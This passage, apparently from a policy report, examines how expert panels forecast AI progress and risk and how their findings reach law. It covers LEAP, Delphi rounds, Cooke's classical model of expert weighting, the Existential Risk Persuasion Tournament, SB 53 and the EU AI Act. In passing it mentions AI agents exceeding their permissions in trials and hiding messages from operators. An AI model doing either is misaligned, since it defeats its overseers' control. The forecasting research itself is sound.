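A standing panel avoids this problem by repeatedly questioning the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a panel of over 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 "superforecasters", people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier geopolitical tournaments. About 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions, so the institute can compare the three groups.

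The institute sends out questions in waves, each on a theme such as science or AI research. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered that wave's questions between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The results appeared on 10 November, eight weeks after the wave closed. Wave 8 closed on 11 May 2026, and its results appeared about three weeks later, on 2 June.

Those three weeks compare well with AI Impacts' 21 months, but some individual forecasts are older. The Forecasting Research Institute says Wave 8 was the first to repeat a question from Wave 1, which ran in the summer of 2025. By then, the panellists' earlier answers to that question were nine months old, even though they had answered other questions more recently.

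A standing panel also needs continuous funding. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to create the panel, or about $45,000 a month. For the AI Impacts survey, Grace mentions paying $50 each to around 2,000 people, which comes to about $100,000 a round before staff time.

#### What the panel disagrees about

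In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) traced about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Discussion could reduce the disagreement if experts hold different information, but reducing their individual uncertainty needs new evidence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. But a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. An assessment that quoted only the median would hide how widely the experts disagreed.

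Comparing panels is harder still. In Wave 8, the median expert put the arrival of artificial general intelligence at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's definition covers only mainly non-physical occupations. AI Impacts' definition covers every task, including physical ones, so its date should be later, but its respondents said 2042. The two groups differ in membership and in how the question was put, and the results don't show which difference matters more.

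Even a carefully designed question can cause confusion. LEAP asked its panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute first reported the average answer for the fastest scenario, 23%, as the chance of that scenario. But if every panellist were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the fastest scenario, they would all expect another scenario to be chosen more often. After criticism in November 2025, the institute corrected its wording.

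#### How the forecasts are doing

In Wave 8, the median expert forecast that the best 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That implied a doubling time of about seven months, the older rate that Bengio and colleagues had also used. METR's May figure had nearly reached 3.4 hours before the survey closed.

The forecast does not formally resolve until the end of 2026, but it already looks too low. The final score may depend on which measurements the institute accepts, because METR did not consider its own June figures for another model to be robust.

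In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. One strong model can prove a benchmark forecast wrong in a day. The results are weaker evidence about LEAP's forecasts of jobs, medicine or scientific discovery, many of which are for 2030 or 2040, so it would be a mistake to raise all of LEAP's forecasts by the same amount.

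A fair track record would include every resolved question and show how often the outcome fell outside the experts' range. Picking out only the surprises makes any panel look worse than it is. If most questions are about distant years, a panel's errors can also go undetected for a long time, so some questions should resolve within months.

### What extra rounds add

Showing experts each other's reasons can correct misunderstandings, but it can also make them copy each other. Either way, their answers move closer together. In this invented example, five experts estimate a quantity whose true value is 30.

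| | Five estimates | Average | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 10, 10, 10, 15, 40 | 17 | 30 |
| Second round, with conformity | 10, 10, 10, 15, 20 | 13 | 10 |
| Second round, with learning | 30, 30, 30, 30, 40 | 32 | 10 |

In the second row, the expert who said 40 gives in to the majority. In the third, she explains that she has seen relevant test results, and the others revise their answers. The spread shrinks by the same amount both times, but the average gets worse in one case and better in the other, so convergence alone is not evidence of accuracy.

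Anonymity protects the lone expert from embarrassment, but she can still see that everyone else disagrees. If the test results are confidential, she may also be unable to give her best reason. The others then see only an unexplained high estimate, which a sensible panel might ignore.

Some of the comments that Saeri and colleagues published show experts responding to each other's reasons. One dismissed the view that bias comes from training choices as a "hand-waving argument", and another was surprised that so few other experts thought the arts and recreation sector was at high risk from toxic content. But these few comments don't show how most of the panel behaved. Some confusion also remained, with one expert still asking whether to measure harm in absolute terms or against what would have happened without AI.

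Three features of the study could affect convergence without anyone learning anything. The survey filled in each expert's earlier answers automatically, so keeping an answer took less effort than changing it. Fifty-eight people did not complete all three rounds, and if those with extreme views were more likely to leave, the remaining answers would look closer together. For at least some questions, experts also saw an AI-generated summary alongside the comments it summarized. A summary that gave one side too much weight could have influenced everyone who relied on it.

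To distinguish learning from conformity, organisers could show half the panel only the group's numbers and the other half only the reasons. If those who see only numbers revise their estimates just as much as those who see reasons, they are probably conforming. Organisers should also measure convergence only among people who answered every round. To test accuracy, they could include a few questions that will resolve within months and compare the errors in the first and last rounds. Saeri and colleagues' probabilities cover the period to September 2030, and even then one outcome per risk would be weak evidence of whether 10% was right.

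The delay is easier to estimate. The second and third rounds added about two months to the study, and the results were published in June 2026, about seven months after the last round. Without the extra rounds, but with the same time for analysis and writing, the results would have come out in April 2026. With all three rounds and LEAP's three-week turnaround, they could have come out in December 2025.

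Extra rounds therefore justify a two-month delay when experts are likely to misread a question or hold different information. They add little when everyone has seen the same few benchmark results, and if the experts are estimating a time horizon that doubles every four months, a two-month delay would leave the answer noticeably more out of date. Organisers can also publish provisional answers before the last round. Saeri and colleagues could have released the September answers in October, marked as provisional, and governments would have had a first estimate about eight months sooner.

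## How experts are ranked and weighted

Saeri and colleagues weighted all their experts equally when averaging the answers. Organisers can instead give more weight to experts with stronger reputations or to those who do better on test questions, and the two methods can favour very different people. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants estimated the chance that various elderly patients would die within 30 days, and also answered 14 questions that tested their judgement. Two surgical residents, doctors still in training, earned 93% of the weight, though a ranking by reputation would probably have put them near the bottom.

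### Citation counts and the h-index

A researcher's citation count is the number of times other papers list their work as a source. The h-index combines citations with the number of papers published, so a researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each, but not 21 with at least 21. Both measures are easy to use because a database supplies them in seconds and researchers don't have to take a test.

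Citation counts and the h-index favour people with long careers. Suppose two researchers do equally good work, each publishing four papers at the start of every year, and every paper collects ten citations a year. After three years, the younger researcher has 240 citations and an h-index of 10. After 12 years, the older one has 3,120 citations and an h-index of 36. Her career is four times as long, but she has 13 times as many citations because her early papers keep collecting them. Dividing citations by years of work doesn't remove the advantage, since she still averages 260 a year to his 80.

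Citation counts also tend to be higher in large subfields, at least for the best-known researchers. If one in 20 new papers cites a subfield's standard reference, its author gains 500 citations a year in a subfield with 10,000 new papers annually, but only ten in a subfield with 200. The leading expert on a small topic, such as how AI agents might hide messages from their operators, could therefore rank below a minor figure in language modelling.

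Citation counts also favour settled topics, because people cite a standard method for as long as they use it, while a new finding has few citations. If the time horizon of AI models doubles every four months, a paper that has had two years to collect citations describes models with 1/64 of the current time horizon. Citations can help organisers find people who know a body of research well, but they are a poor guide to who understands the newest models.

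### Whether status predicts accuracy

Colleagues may know about recent work that citation databases miss, so peer ratings could be a better guide. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested peer ratings with 123 experts in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. Participants briefly introduced themselves, then privately rated how well they expected themselves and each other to do on test questions, on a scale from 0 to 10. A person's status was the average rating from the others.

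Each group then answered five to ten factual questions from its own field, for example about unpublished experimental results. As in the IDEA protocol, participants answered privately, saw the group's answers, usually discussed them and answered again. Burgman and colleagues measured how far each person's best guesses were from the truth.

| Correlation | Range across the six workshops |
|---|---|
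| Status and years of experience | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Status and number of publications | −0.12 to 0.59 |
| Status and self-rating | 0.68 to 0.94 |
| Status and error, before discussion | −0.39 to 0.22 |
| Status and error, after discussion | −0.47 to 0.12 |

None of the 12 correlations between experts' status and their error was statistically significant. Peer ratings closely matched people's opinions of themselves, even in groups where most participants were strangers and had heard only a one-minute introduction. A panel that relies on peer ratings may therefore select people who present themselves well.

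The study does not show that status is useless. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so each workshop could have missed a modest effect of status. Five of the six correlations after discussion were negative, and the average of all six is about −0.2. A correlation of that size would mean that status accounts for about 5% of the differences in accuracy, which is too little to justify letting one eminent person decide.

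Burgman and colleagues also found that the group's average answer was usually at least as accurate as the highest-status member's. This comparison favours the group, because they used the group's average from after discussion but the individual's answers from before it. They tested knowledge of biological facts, not forecasts about technology, and counted publications rather than citations.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of natural resource management, compares 76 participants and likewise finds no clear difference in performance by age, title or type of employer. It does report some evidence that people with at least one publication were better calibrated than those with none. That might justify asking whether a candidate has published at all, but not ranking candidates by how much they have published.

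### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, the best-known method for weighting experts by tested performance. It uses seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For each question, an expert gives three values that she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of exceeding the true answer.

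The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Let *p* be these expected shares, *s* the shares that actually occur and *N* the number of seed questions. The relative entropy of *s* to *p* measures how far apart they are:

*I(s,p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)*

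An empty bin adds zero to *I(s,p)*. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds *2N·I(s,p)*. This is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would look at least this badly calibrated by chance.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reanalysed 45 published studies, in which the median number of seed questions was ten. The scores below are for ten questions.

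| True answers in the four bins | Outside the expert's 90% ranges | *2N·I(s,p)* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 8 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

For the first expert, *s* is 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, so *I(s,p)* is 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.9. This is the best possible result with ten questions, because no bin can contain half an answer. The last expert's ranges were far too narrow, and her score is about 160,000 times lower than the first expert's.

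The score also depends on the number of questions. If an expert had the second row's shares over 20 questions instead of 10, her score would fall from 0.10 to 0.006, because the longer test gives more evidence that her ranges are too narrow. Organisers therefore cannot directly compare scores from tests of different lengths.

#### From scores to weights

An expert could do fairly well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores informativeness. For each question, the organisers take the range that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extend it by 10% at each end. They score an expert by how tightly her probabilities are concentrated within that range:

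*Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)*

Here *rₖ* is the fraction of the range that bin *k* takes up. If the range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 45, 50 and 55 scores 1.76. The organisers average these scores over the questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her informativeness if her calibration reaches a cut-off, and zero otherwise. Calibration affects the weight more than informativeness does. In this example, halving the width of a range raises informativeness by about half, while two more answers outside the ranges can cut calibration by a factor of eight. If the first expert in the table scores 1.15 for informativeness and the second scores 1.76, the first gets 84% of their combined weight and the second 16%. With a cut-off of 0.05, the last two experts get no weight.

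The organisers try different cut-offs. For each one, they score the combined answer on the seed questions as if it came from another expert, and they keep the cut-off that gives the best score.

### Performance weights and equal weights

The model seems to detect expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than its students on both measures for technical questions. But most experts do badly on calibration. In Calleo's data, 75% of 453 experts scored below 0.05.

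Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when tested on the seed questions used to set them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* raises two objections to an earlier comparison of this kind. The researchers scored both methods with the classical model's own formula, which may favour the weights built from it. They also tested both methods on the same questions they had used to set the performance weights, which gave those weights an advantage.

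The World Health Organization (WHO) used the model to estimate how much disease comes from food. Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016) report in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* that only four of the WHO's 72 experts had a calibration score above 0.05. Performance weights did better than equal weights on 69% of 112 panels. This comparison again used the same questions that set the weights, and the panels shared many members, so their results are not independent.

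Equal weights did better in the WHO study than those totals suggest. The equally weighted averages had acceptable calibration, even though almost none of the individual experts did. But they were vaguer than the performance-weighted averages, with an average informativeness of 0.52 compared with 1.14. On the scale from 0 to 100, that roughly corresponds to a range of 42 points for equal weights and 20 for performance weights.

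#### Tests on new questions

A fairer test is to set the weights using one group of questions and compare the methods on another. Colson and Cooke point out that organisers can rarely compare methods on the questions a study was meant to answer, because the true values seldom become known. According to Cooke (2013), *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, various researchers have instead split the seed questions into a training set and a test set. With ten questions, training on eight leaves only two for the test, so each split gives a noisy result.

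Aspinall and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance weights also did better than equal weights on questions that weren't used to set the weights. In a study of invasive carp in Lake Erie, the performance-weighted combination was somewhat less accurate on such questions than on the ones used to set the weights, but still better than equal weights, according to *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*.

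Calleo tested the methods on 40 new questions with simulated panels of eight experts, some of them biased or overconfident. Performance weights without a cut-off reduced the average error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the cut-off chosen as Cooke recommends, the change in error ranged from a 6% reduction to a 1% increase. The cut-off put nearly all the weight on one or two experts, which lost most of the benefit of averaging. Simulated experts may differ from real ones, but the result suggests that organisers should be more cautious about excluding people than about weighting them.

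### Objections to the scores

According to Calleo, critics object that the weights are sensitive to the choice of seed questions, and that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. Under a proper rule, an expert gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. Aspinall and colleagues reply that the final weight rewards honesty in the long run. But a panel may use only ten questions, and an expert who understood the formula could deliberately give a wrong range on one of them to bring her share of misses closer to the expected share. The calibration score also counts a near miss the same as an enormous one.

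Calleo's own objection is that the formula assumes the seed questions are independent. Suppose an expert predicts ten AI benchmark scores, and AI then improves slightly faster than she expected. Nine of the ten answers fall within her 90% ranges but above her middle values, and the tenth falls above its range. Her ranges contain 90% of the answers, yet she scores only 0.003, because the formula treats one surprise about the pace of AI as ten separate mistakes.

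In three studies on conflict and on oil markets, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. He then recalculated the weights in all 45 studies, assuming that each study's seed questions were equivalent to half as many independent ones. The weights changed by more than 5% in 44% of studies, but the highest-weighted expert changed in only 9%.

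Calibration scores can be corrected for how the questions are related, but the result is uncertain. In a terrorism study, Calleo's method raised one expert's score from 0.015 to 0.079, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Under other assumptions about how the questions were related, the corrected score ranged from 0.017 to 0.145. In the simulations, the corrections did not improve the combined forecasts and sometimes made them slightly worse, so they are more useful for deciding how much to trust a score than for improving an estimate.

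Short tests also miss many poor experts. One simulation used 30 independent seed questions to test a typical overconfident expert, whose ranges were 65% as wide as they should have been. The calibration score identified this expert only 65% of the time. When the questions were moderately related, the rate fell to about 34% after allowing for false rejections. A panel with ten questions is even less likely to distinguish a good expert from a lucky one.

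### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute compared subject experts with superforecasters, people with a proven forecasting record, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were split roughly evenly between the two groups. They forecast individually, then worked in teams, exchanged arguments and revised their answers. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasons.

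Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports the median answers of up to 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts. A catastrophe meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
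| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimates for 2100 are about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. Neither group's estimates are comparable with the Delphi study's, which used a much lower threshold for a catastrophe.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument moved neither side much. They suggest that people look for confirming evidence when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

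The experts in the tournament may not represent their field. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of experts across all subjects had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, which has long worried about AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another reader noted that members of the public gave far lower estimates of the chance of extinction when they answered in odds instead of percentages. Nobody knows how much that wording would have affected the tournament's participants.

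#### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasts for 2100 could not be scored in time to award prizes, so the institute also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts and rewarded those who came closest. Superforecasters did better at this than experts, and in both groups the best predictors gave lower estimates of risk than the rest. The median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 was 3% among the top fifth of AI experts, compared with 12% among all AI experts.

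This is weak evidence for the lower estimates. The top fifth was only five people, and Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had spent years discussing forecasts together. Predicting what a group will say is also a different skill from predicting what will happen, so if the whole group is wrong, the people who best anticipate its mistake will score highest.

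#### How the AI forecasts turned out

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
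| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four questions. If the questions were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how quickly language models improved, so in the extreme case they count as only one test, which would favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

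Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. The typical member of either group did not beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing one group over the other. Because the median counts every forecast equally, this result supports equal weights.

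### Whether short-term skill transfers

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the tournament's more accurate forecasters did not hold different views on long-term risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The accuracy scores mostly came from questions about energy, weapons and technology over two or three years, so they may be a poor measure of anyone's judgement of AI in 2100.

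Waiting will not settle which group is right either. The superforecasters gave a 97.87% chance that no AI catastrophe would happen by 2100, and the experts gave 88%. Even 78 years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the superforecasters by only 1.11 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the experts by almost 6 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to help anyone.

Organisers can instead test the steps that lead to an estimate. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe usually makes at least two claims: that AI will become very capable, and that people will fail to control it. Benchmark questions test only the first. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, up from 0.225% without that condition. The experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%. The two groups still differed by a factor of six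 when they assumed the same technology, so the experts' better benchmark forecasts settle only part of the dispute.

Researchers could test the second claim by asking experts to forecast whether a particular safeguard will survive a planned attack, or how often agents in the next round of trials will exceed their permissions. Forecasting these well would be more relevant to loss of control than forecasting mathematics scores well. But the forecasts would still concern failures that testers can observe and repeat, and a catastrophe might involve a combination of events that no test includes.

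### Seed questions for AI safety

Good seed questions resemble the judgements that a panel has to make but have answers that will soon be known. According to *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, the organisers may learn the answers after the interviews, as long as the study is still under way. The WHO study included questions about official figures due to appear in a later annual report. An AI panel could be asked about the results of tests that AISI or METR has finished but not published.

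| Question | When the answer arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What did an unpublished test find? | At once | Some experts may have inside knowledge |
| What will be the best score on a named benchmark in three months? | Three months | Shares a cause with other benchmark questions |
| How often will a planned attack beat a named safeguard? | Weeks to months | Details of the test may decide the answer |
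| How many incidents will a database add next quarter? | Three to four months | Depends partly on how hard people look |
| How well did a model released last year do? | At once | Experts may remember the answer |

For biological weapons, organisers could ask experts to predict smaller steps, such as how many participants in a planned trial will complete a harmless laboratory procedure. For jobs, they could ask about employment statistics that are about to be published. These questions would show whether an expert's ranges are too narrow, but they would not test predictions of mass deaths or lasting unemployment.

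Experts' test scores go out of date as quickly as a former employee's inside knowledge. A score from a year ago doesn't show whether the expert has kept up since. A panel could let results expire after six months and add five new questions each quarter, so that every expert is always scored on ten recent questions. Standing panels such as LEAP are well suited to this.

Ten questions about language models would mostly test how well experts predict the pace of progress. A panel could also ask about safeguards, incidents, prices and laboratory skills, though some of those questions would be less relevant to the judgement it needs. It could also score a simple trend line on the same questions. If most experts do worse than the trend line, the panel learns something useful about its forecasts without ranking anyone.

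Eminent experts may be willing to take a test. Only one of the 124 participants in Burgman and colleagues' workshops refused permission to use their answers. However, those participants did not have to defend their scores in public, and government nominees might be more reluctant.

### Minority views and the case for equal weights

Ranking experts can make a panel's estimate depend almost entirely on one person. In a study of political violence, Calleo found that the standard method gave 98% of the weight to one of the 15 experts he scored. All 15 were poorly calibrated, with calibration scores below 0.001, so the method had mostly picked the least bad of them. An official who saw only the final estimate might think that 15 people supported it.

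Suppose one member of a ten-person AI panel puts the chance that a safeguard will fail at 60%, while the others each say 5%. With equal weights, the average is 10.5%. If she gets only 1% of the weight because she did badly on benchmark questions, the average drops to about 5.6%, so her warning barely affects it. She may still be right, because her score measures how well she judged uncertainty on other questions, not how good her evidence is on this one.

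Performance weights can also let a minority view prevail, as they did in the hip fracture study, where the two residents estimated a lower risk of death than the panel's average but had tested well. But the organisers couldn't have known which minority the weights would favour until they had the scores, so performance weighting doesn't reliably protect dissent. Equal weights don't guarantee that protection either, since the median of the ten AI estimates is 5% whatever the dissenter's estimate is.

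Equal weights are practical because they need no seed questions, so nobody can manipulate them by choosing which questions to ask. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* also cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that performance weights are themselves uncertain, a problem equal weights avoid. Equal weights save time too. Hanea and Nane call Cooke's method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, and a panel trying to report within months may struggle to write and check good seed questions.

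Performance weights are easier to justify when the experts answer many independent questions similar to the real one, as they might for the next quarter's cyberattack tests. A narrower range is then useful, and the organisers can soon check whether it was right. For catastrophic or distant harms, where nobody has shown that test scores predict accuracy, equal weights are the better default. A panel can still publish a performance-weighted estimate beside the equally weighted one, along with the individual answers and the reasons given by anyone whose answer is far from the rest.

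## How findings reach policy decisions

An estimate helps only if someone with authority acts on it. Assessors have little control over what a parliament or regulator does next, and their response can take longer than writing the assessment.

### Why decisions are slow

FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the stages of SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models. The bill's sponsor introduced it on 7 January 2025, the Senate passed it on 28 May and the Assembly on 12 September, and it became law on 29 September. Nearly nine months is quick for a new law, but a time horizon that doubles every four months would have more than quadrupled in that time.

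EU lawmakers often set dates years ahead. Developers of general-purpose models had to follow the AI Act from August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, were due to apply on the same day. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed many of them to December 2027 and took effect only six days before the old deadline. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* lists some of the problems behind the amendment, including missing technical standards and countries that were late to name their regulators, neither of which a more current report on AI in hiring would have fixed.

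Consultation also takes time, though it can bring in evidence that officials lack. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) classifies the evidence cited in public comments on US federal AI policy. Some commenters are "issue advocates", who introduce evidence that narrows the choice towards the policy they favour. Officials then need time and expertise to check what they receive.

Many regulators are short of that expertise. The EU's model evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that the EU has since announced 38 more staff for its AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

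Governments can agree on the evidence and still want different policies. France and Germany asked the EU to apply its strictest rules to fewer models, to spare their own companies the cost. Researchers can estimate that cost, but not how much safety is worth paying for. Foreign pressure also affects decisions. Soares reports that when the EU announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the bloc would pay "a very big price".

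### Informing a decision and causing one

A report informs a decision if officials use it to understand their options, but it causes the decision only if they would have chosen differently without it. Officials can quote a report at length and still do what they had already planned.

SB 53 shows how hard it is to tell whether a report shaped a law that cites it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) praises the principles of the governor's expert working group and cites its report. That report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), calls transparency critical for producing evidence, and SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose information. But some of the law's provisions are older than the report. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, also included whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster called CalCompute, according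 to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

The working group published its report in June 2025, after the Senate had passed its version of SB 53 and before the Assembly voted. Comparing the Senate and Assembly versions would show which changes followed the report, and which of those changes matched recommendations that no earlier bill had contained.

| Evidence of influence | What it supports | How it can mislead |
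|---|---|---|
| Officials received the report | Influence was possible | They may not have read it |
| A law cites the report | Lawmakers found it useful to cite | It may justify a choice they had already made |
| A draft changed as the report recommended | Influence is plausible | Another event may explain the change |
| Memos from the time show officials changing their minds because of it | Influence is likely | Officials may write memos to justify themselves |
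| A similar government without the report chose differently | The report may have made the difference | Governments differ in many other ways |

Before releasing a report, a panel could prepare for this test by listing the relevant draft laws and their provisions. A year later, it could check what had changed and ask the officials why.

### Five ways to connect findings to decisions

| Mechanism | Trigger | Deadline | Who has to act | Use by early October 2026 |
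|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before a meeting | The meeting | Its date | Nobody | The UN panel's report in July |
| Yearly review in SB 53 | The calendar | 1 January 2027, then every year | A state department must make recommendations | The first review is not yet due |
| EU computing threshold | The Commission finds a change necessary | None | The Commission | No change as of late July |
| EU expert alert | The scientific panel suspects a risk | None for a response | Nobody, though the Commission may act | No alert appears to be public |
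| If-then rule | A test result crosses a set level | Set in advance, if at all | Usually the developer | Twelve developers have published frameworks |

#### Timing a report to a meeting

The UN panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, before the Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July. At the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres said the report was going to every government that morning and told them not to wait. The UN expected more than 30 of the panel's 40 members to be in Geneva to answer questions.

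A well-timed report reaches the right people while they are discussing the subject. Missing the meeting by a week would have meant waiting ten months for the next one, in May 2027. But governments had only three working days to read the report, counting the day of release, and a delegation usually needs longer than that to agree on a new position at home. The dialogue also could not make binding rules, so the report could at most influence what governments decided later.

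#### Yearly reviews in California

California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend whether to change these definitions. It must consider scientific literature, international standards and the views of academics, companies and the open-source community.

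In the final version of SB 53, legislators kept the power to change the law's definitions, and the department can only recommend changes. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" starting in 2027, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The Assembly committee's proposed amendments to SB 1047 would have let a new state agency update that bill's main definition starting the same year.

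This makes the definitions more predictable for companies but slower to change. If the department recommended a new definition on 1 January 2027 and a bill adopting it took as long as SB 53 did, the bill would become law in late September 2027 and, like most California laws, take effect the following January. By then, the evidence behind the definition would be at least a year old.

#### Changing the EU's computing threshold

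The EU imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission must amend this number "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art. It does so by a delegated act, without a new law, but the European Parliament and the Council of member states have three months to object and can extend that to six.

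As developers use more computing power, ordinary models cross the threshold, but better algorithms also let developers build capable models that stay below it. Raising the threshold would help with the first problem and worsen the second. The European Commission says it could also add other thresholds, or designate a model individually because of its capabilities, number of users or access to tools.

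The Commission has so far been slow to use its power to update the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. Experts including Bengio supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, though tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months. The legal text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

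The EU took just over eight months to propose, pass and bring into force the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules. This procedure is normally slower, but it had a fixed deadline, while the Commission's review of the threshold has none.

#### Alerts from the EU's scientific panel

The EU's 60-member scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs only reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.

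A simple majority of the panel can approve an alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission may then request documents, evaluate the model, ask for changes or designate it as a systemic risk. A third of the members can also support a request for information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse the request.

An alert can therefore reach the regulator much faster than a yearly report, but the Commission has no deadline for responding and does not have to act. If it had to publish a reply within, say, 30 days, it could still decline an alert but could not ignore one. The members took office only in June 2026, so the lack of a public alert so far is weak evidence of whether the system works.

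### If-then rules

An if-then rule sets the response before the evidence arrives. For example, a developer might promise that if tests show a model can carry out a certain cyberattack, it will delay the release until safeguards block nearly all attempts to misuse the model. After testing, the developer only has to check whether the model can carry out the attack and, if so, whether the safeguards meet the standard.

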